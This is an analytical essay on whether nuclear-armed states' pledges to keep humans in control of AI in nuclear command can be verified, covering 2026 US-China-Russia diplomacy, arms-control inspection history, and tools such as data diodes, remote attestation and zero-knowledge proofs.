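New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May, the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to basic principles. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI may now be one of the easier nuclear subjects to discuss, because so many governments are worried about it.

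At their September summit, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, as part of a new dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

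Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent's account is also one side's description of a conversation, whereas both governments published the same words in 2024. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI at the meeting, but Trump opposed global rules on the technology.

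President Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way meeting on 19 November. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms control commitments. Before the summit, the press had reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

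Arms Control Today reported in November that nuclear-weapon states had consulted. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, describes closed consultations that cover AI risks among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). These reports give little evidence of what the states discussed, and outsiders can't tell whether Russia offered a pledge of its own.

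### Why inspectors could count missiles

Arms control has often worked between governments that distrusted each other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of three kinds of agreement: limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, bans on nuclear tests, and promises by other states not to build nuclear weapons. The strongest verification system of each kind has no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known serious attempts at cheating.

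For missiles, each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other side checked the declaration with satellites and inspections of selected bases. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years and checked departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder problem under the same treaty. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

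These methods can work even if inspectors see only a small sample. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on 20 of its 400 missiles, and inspectors open ten missiles, chosen at random, each year. The chance that they miss all 20 in one year is roughly (380/400)¹⁰, or 60%. Over three years it falls to about 21%, so inspectors would probably catch the country. This assumes that the country can't remove the extra warheads after inspectors name a missile and before they open it. Removing a warhead takes a crew with a crane hours, so treaties can prevent this by freezing movement at the base.

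### Why software is different

Operators can replace a file of weights in seconds. If they load the approved software whenever inspectors arrive and switch back afterwards, the same calculation gives a zero chance of detection, no matter how many computers the inspectors choose. A government can also keep any number of copies, and inspectors have no factory gate at which to count them.

An AI adviser also cannot be seen from outside. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and perhaps the data centre where a large model was trained, but a small classifier could run on one ordinary processor in an existing building. A briefing tool might be a window on an officer's screen, and even an inspector standing beside the officer might not know whether a person or a model had written the text.

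Inspection would also reveal more than it does with missiles. Counting warheads does little to help an enemy destroy them, but an inspector who examined the classifier's weights could help to design decoys that fool it, and one who traced a command network would learn which cables to cut. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating often exposes too much else. This risk may matter most to China, which has fewer warheads to spare if an enemy learns how to disable some of them. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* gives its arsenal as more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

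Even a full inspection might not show whether a state is keeping its promise. With missiles, experts from both sides can repeat a physical measurement and get the same result. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nothing comparable exists for AI, because interpretability research doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Declarations and exchanges

The least intrusive step is a fuller declaration. A government could publish which functions it bars AI from, which systems the promise covers and what the responsible officer has to do. This would show which commitments the government is willing to be held to publicly. It could still lie, or define "decision" so narrowly that the word covers only the final signature. Nuclear-armed states already accept short declarations, and a detailed one would be more useful because a defector or a leaked contract could show that it was false.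 But other states would also need to search for what a declaration leaves out. Baker found that an early system for checking civil nuclear sites concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones.

States could also exchange safety methods, such as ways to keep exercise data out of live warning systems or to measure how often officers catch planted errors. An exchange would show whether the other side understands the problem, though not whether it uses the methods at home. A government could send articulate scientists who have never worked on its nuclear systems. The US-China dialogue may start such exchanges for commercial models, and Perry World House notes that many testing practices for AI are already partly public, so governments can discuss them without describing classified programmes. Perry World House also argues that rapid progress in AI matters less than people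 suppose, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Governments could accept exchanges about general methods but would be much warier of sharing results, because a list of the faults that testers look for would help others work out which faults the tests miss.

Joint exercises and channels for reporting incidents have good precedents. In December 1999, when governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000, Russian officers came to Colorado to watch missile-warning data with Americans over the new year. Officers at a similar joint centre could rehearse what each side would do if an AI system reported an attack that wasn't happening. This would show how those officers respond, but their government could behave differently in a real crisis. A government could also misuse an incident channel, for example by blaming a real attack on faulty software to delay a response.

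A channel also works only if people pass the message on. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the crews. The missing details about the US-China channel matter because a similar failure could happen there. Hotlines and launch notices are mature tools that nuclear-armed states accept, but a channel for AI incidents has only been agreed. Public descriptions of it refer to incidents in general and mention no special rule for nuclear systems.

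### Letting rivals watch and inspect

A demonstration of the procedure would go further. Under past treaties, states displayed missiles and bombers to each other's inspectors so that the inspectors could learn their distinguishing features. A government could likewise invite observers to a training centre to watch a crew receive an order, check it and turn its keys. The observers would learn that a procedure with human steps exists and that the equipment in the room can be operated that way. They wouldn't know whether the real command centre used the same equipment, or whether a second route bypassed the crew, as an automated retaliation system might. A state could probably accept a demonstration on training equipment and could arrange one with existing technology, but there seems to be no public example involving AI.

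Inspectors could check more if they concentrated on one interface, such as the one between the network that analyses intelligence and the network that sends launch orders. One safeguard there is a *data diode*, a link that carries data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. If the diode pointed from the launch network to the analysis network, the launch network could report its status, but AI on the analysis network could send nothing back over that link. Inspectors could confirm this without reading any code.

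Inspectors couldn't confirm that no other link exists. A hidden cable or radio would defeat the inspection, just as secret facilities defeated the early checks on civil nuclear sites. The diode is commercial equipment, but there is no agreed procedure for inspecting one in a rival's command centre. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors in, so such visits are conceivable. But a command centre is more sensitive than a missile base because losing it could paralyse many weapons at once. A state might allow inspections only at a relay station away from the main centre.

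### Hardware that reports what is running

*Remote attestation* is a way for a computer to report which software it has loaded. It relies on a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. A protected chip starts with a fixed value *R* and updates it as each program *P* loads:

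*R* → *H*(*R*, *H*(*P*))

The final value, *R*, depends on every program loaded and the order of loading. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs both that number and *R* with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and *R* matches the approved value, the inspector knows this chip loaded the approved software.

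This would partly solve the problem of swapping, because inspectors could check the software at any time, even from another continent. But the check covers only the chip's own computer, so an operator could leave the approved software running there and take the real advice from another machine. An operator with physical access might also steal the key. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere extracted attestation keys from current Intel processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and a nuclear-armed state could spend far more.

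Choosing who makes the chip is also difficult. No government would install a rival's chip in its command system, because it might contain a switch to shut the system down, and the rival wouldn't trust a chip made by the host. Warhead inspectors face a similar problem with their instruments. The host could supply a batch of identical chips and let the rival's inspectors pick some at random to take apart and others to install. This would catch many alterations but would give the rival a detailed look at the hardware.

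The basic technology of attestation is mature, and cloud companies use it routinely, but its use between rival governments in nuclear command is not yet mature. Baker is cautiously optimistic about a different use, using chips to help verify rules on training large models. He thinks enough research and preparation could reduce the difficulties to ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. But that approach depends on finding thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and the missile-warning classifier could be too small to need them.

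Baker also recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, two governments might start with attestation in a civilian data centre. Nuclear command would come last, if at all, because every urgent repair would change the software's fingerprint, and a rival that noticed the change during a crisis might interpret it as preparation for war.

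### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2014, the arms control researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version to confirm that a warhead matches a genuine one without disclosing its design. Neutrons pass through the warhead into a set of detectors. The host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand, so that a genuine warhead will bring the total in each to an agreed number, say 5,000. If the warhead is genuine, every detector reads about 5,000, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

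The host prepares two sets of detectors that are supposed to be identical, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on a warhead known to be genuine and which to use on the one in question. A host who has prepared one set to suit a fake escapes detection only if the inspector uses that set on the fake. The chance of escaping is one in two per round, and about one in 1,000 over ten rounds.

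The software version starts with a commitment. A state combines its program or weights *w* with a secret random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*w*, *r*)

This fixes *w* without revealing it. The state can later prove that the program behind *c* produced a certain output, or that it has a certain property, such as never issuing a launch order without two valid codes from a crew. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a method that can prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes. That is too slow for a warning that lasts half an hour, but a state could prove a fixed property of a short program in advance.

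A dishonest state could commit to a harmless program, prove everything it was asked to prove about that program, and then run a different one. The warhead method is stronger here because its detectors measure the object being verified. With software, inspectors would also need evidence that the working computer runs the program covered by the proof, which again requires attestation, with its weaknesses. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle to acceptance than with ordinary inspection, but the state would still have to disclose the exact rule it was proving, which could reveal how its forces receive orders. As of 2026, zero-knowledge proofs for nuclear command are a research idea.

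### One launch order

Suppose a country wants to show that its main command centre cannot send a launch order without a human act. In one hypothetical design, the missile crews' equipment rejects any order without a digital signature. A sealed module makes the signature, and it has power only while two officers hold down spring-loaded switches on opposite sides of a room.

Inspectors could trace the wires and confirm with a meter that the module has no power when either switch is open. The module could attest that it runs a 2,000-line program that both countries have read. Engineers could prove that the program signs only one order each time the officers press the switches, and that the receiving equipment checks every signature. Seals and cameras could make it harder to change the wiring after the inspectors leave.

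This would be good evidence about one device. The country could still have another module with the same signing key, and it would almost certainly have a backup in case an attack destroyed the command centre. Someone could also fit the switches with motors and cover the cameras. The inspectors could make those tricks harder, but they could conclude only that orders that come through the inspected module require a human act while the seals are intact.

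Now suppose that a language model wrote the briefing that persuaded the leader to attack. The leader gives the order, and the two officers press their switches. The meter, the signature and the program all behave exactly as they would if human analysts had written the briefing. If *A* means that AI shaped the advice and *E* is everything the inspectors recorded, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of *A* after *E* = odds of *A* before *E* × P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | not *A*)

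The evidence is equally likely whether or not AI shaped the leader's briefings, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An inspector who put the chance that it did at 60% before a flawless inspection would still put it at 60% afterward.

To learn more, the inspectors would have to trace the information back through the emergency conference, the staff who prepared it and the intelligence agencies behind them. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that. Even if one did, an officer could retype a model's summary from one screen into another, and the inspectors might not be able to trace it. States can therefore offer some evidence for a promise about launch orders, but hardly any for a promise about what informs a decision. The British, French and American pledges are better than China's because they cover what informs a decision, which also makes them harder to check.

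### Whether an unchecked promise is worth having

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had called for a statement like the 2024 one, described it to War on the Rocks as a valuable first step. A public promise is useful because it gives officials something to cite when a contractor or a general proposes to automate a launch, and it gives diplomats agreed wording to start from. Unverified promises have also sometimes changed what states do. In 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and both countries withdrew most of them without inspections.

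States also have less reason to cheat on a promise of human control than on a limit on missiles. Secretly building extra missiles adds military power, but secretly letting a computer launch them risks an accidental war and adds little deterrence, because an enemy can't be deterred by a machine it doesn't know about. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might still see an advantage, so the argument applies better to Britain or the United States than to Russia.

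The critics' best historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, while other governments assumed that the treaty had largely dealt with the problem. A promise on nuclear AI might be similarly misleading. Perry World House observes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, although they haven't formally committed to renouncing one. The 2024 statement doesn't mention warnings, but the public might hear "human control" and conclude that a false AI warning can't start a war.

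The incentives also differ for AI advice, because faster analysis could give a country an advantage in a crisis and outsiders would not see it. The case for trusting an unchecked promise is therefore reasonable for automated launch but weak for AI used at any earlier stage.

A promise gives false comfort if it leads officials to put off or drop other precautions. If American officials cited China's statement as a reason to delay the incident channel, or to skip fail-safe reviews, which need no one else's consent, the statement would make the United States less safe. They can welcome the statement and still plan for a crisis in which the Chinese officer who answers the phone is relying on a machine-generated summary.
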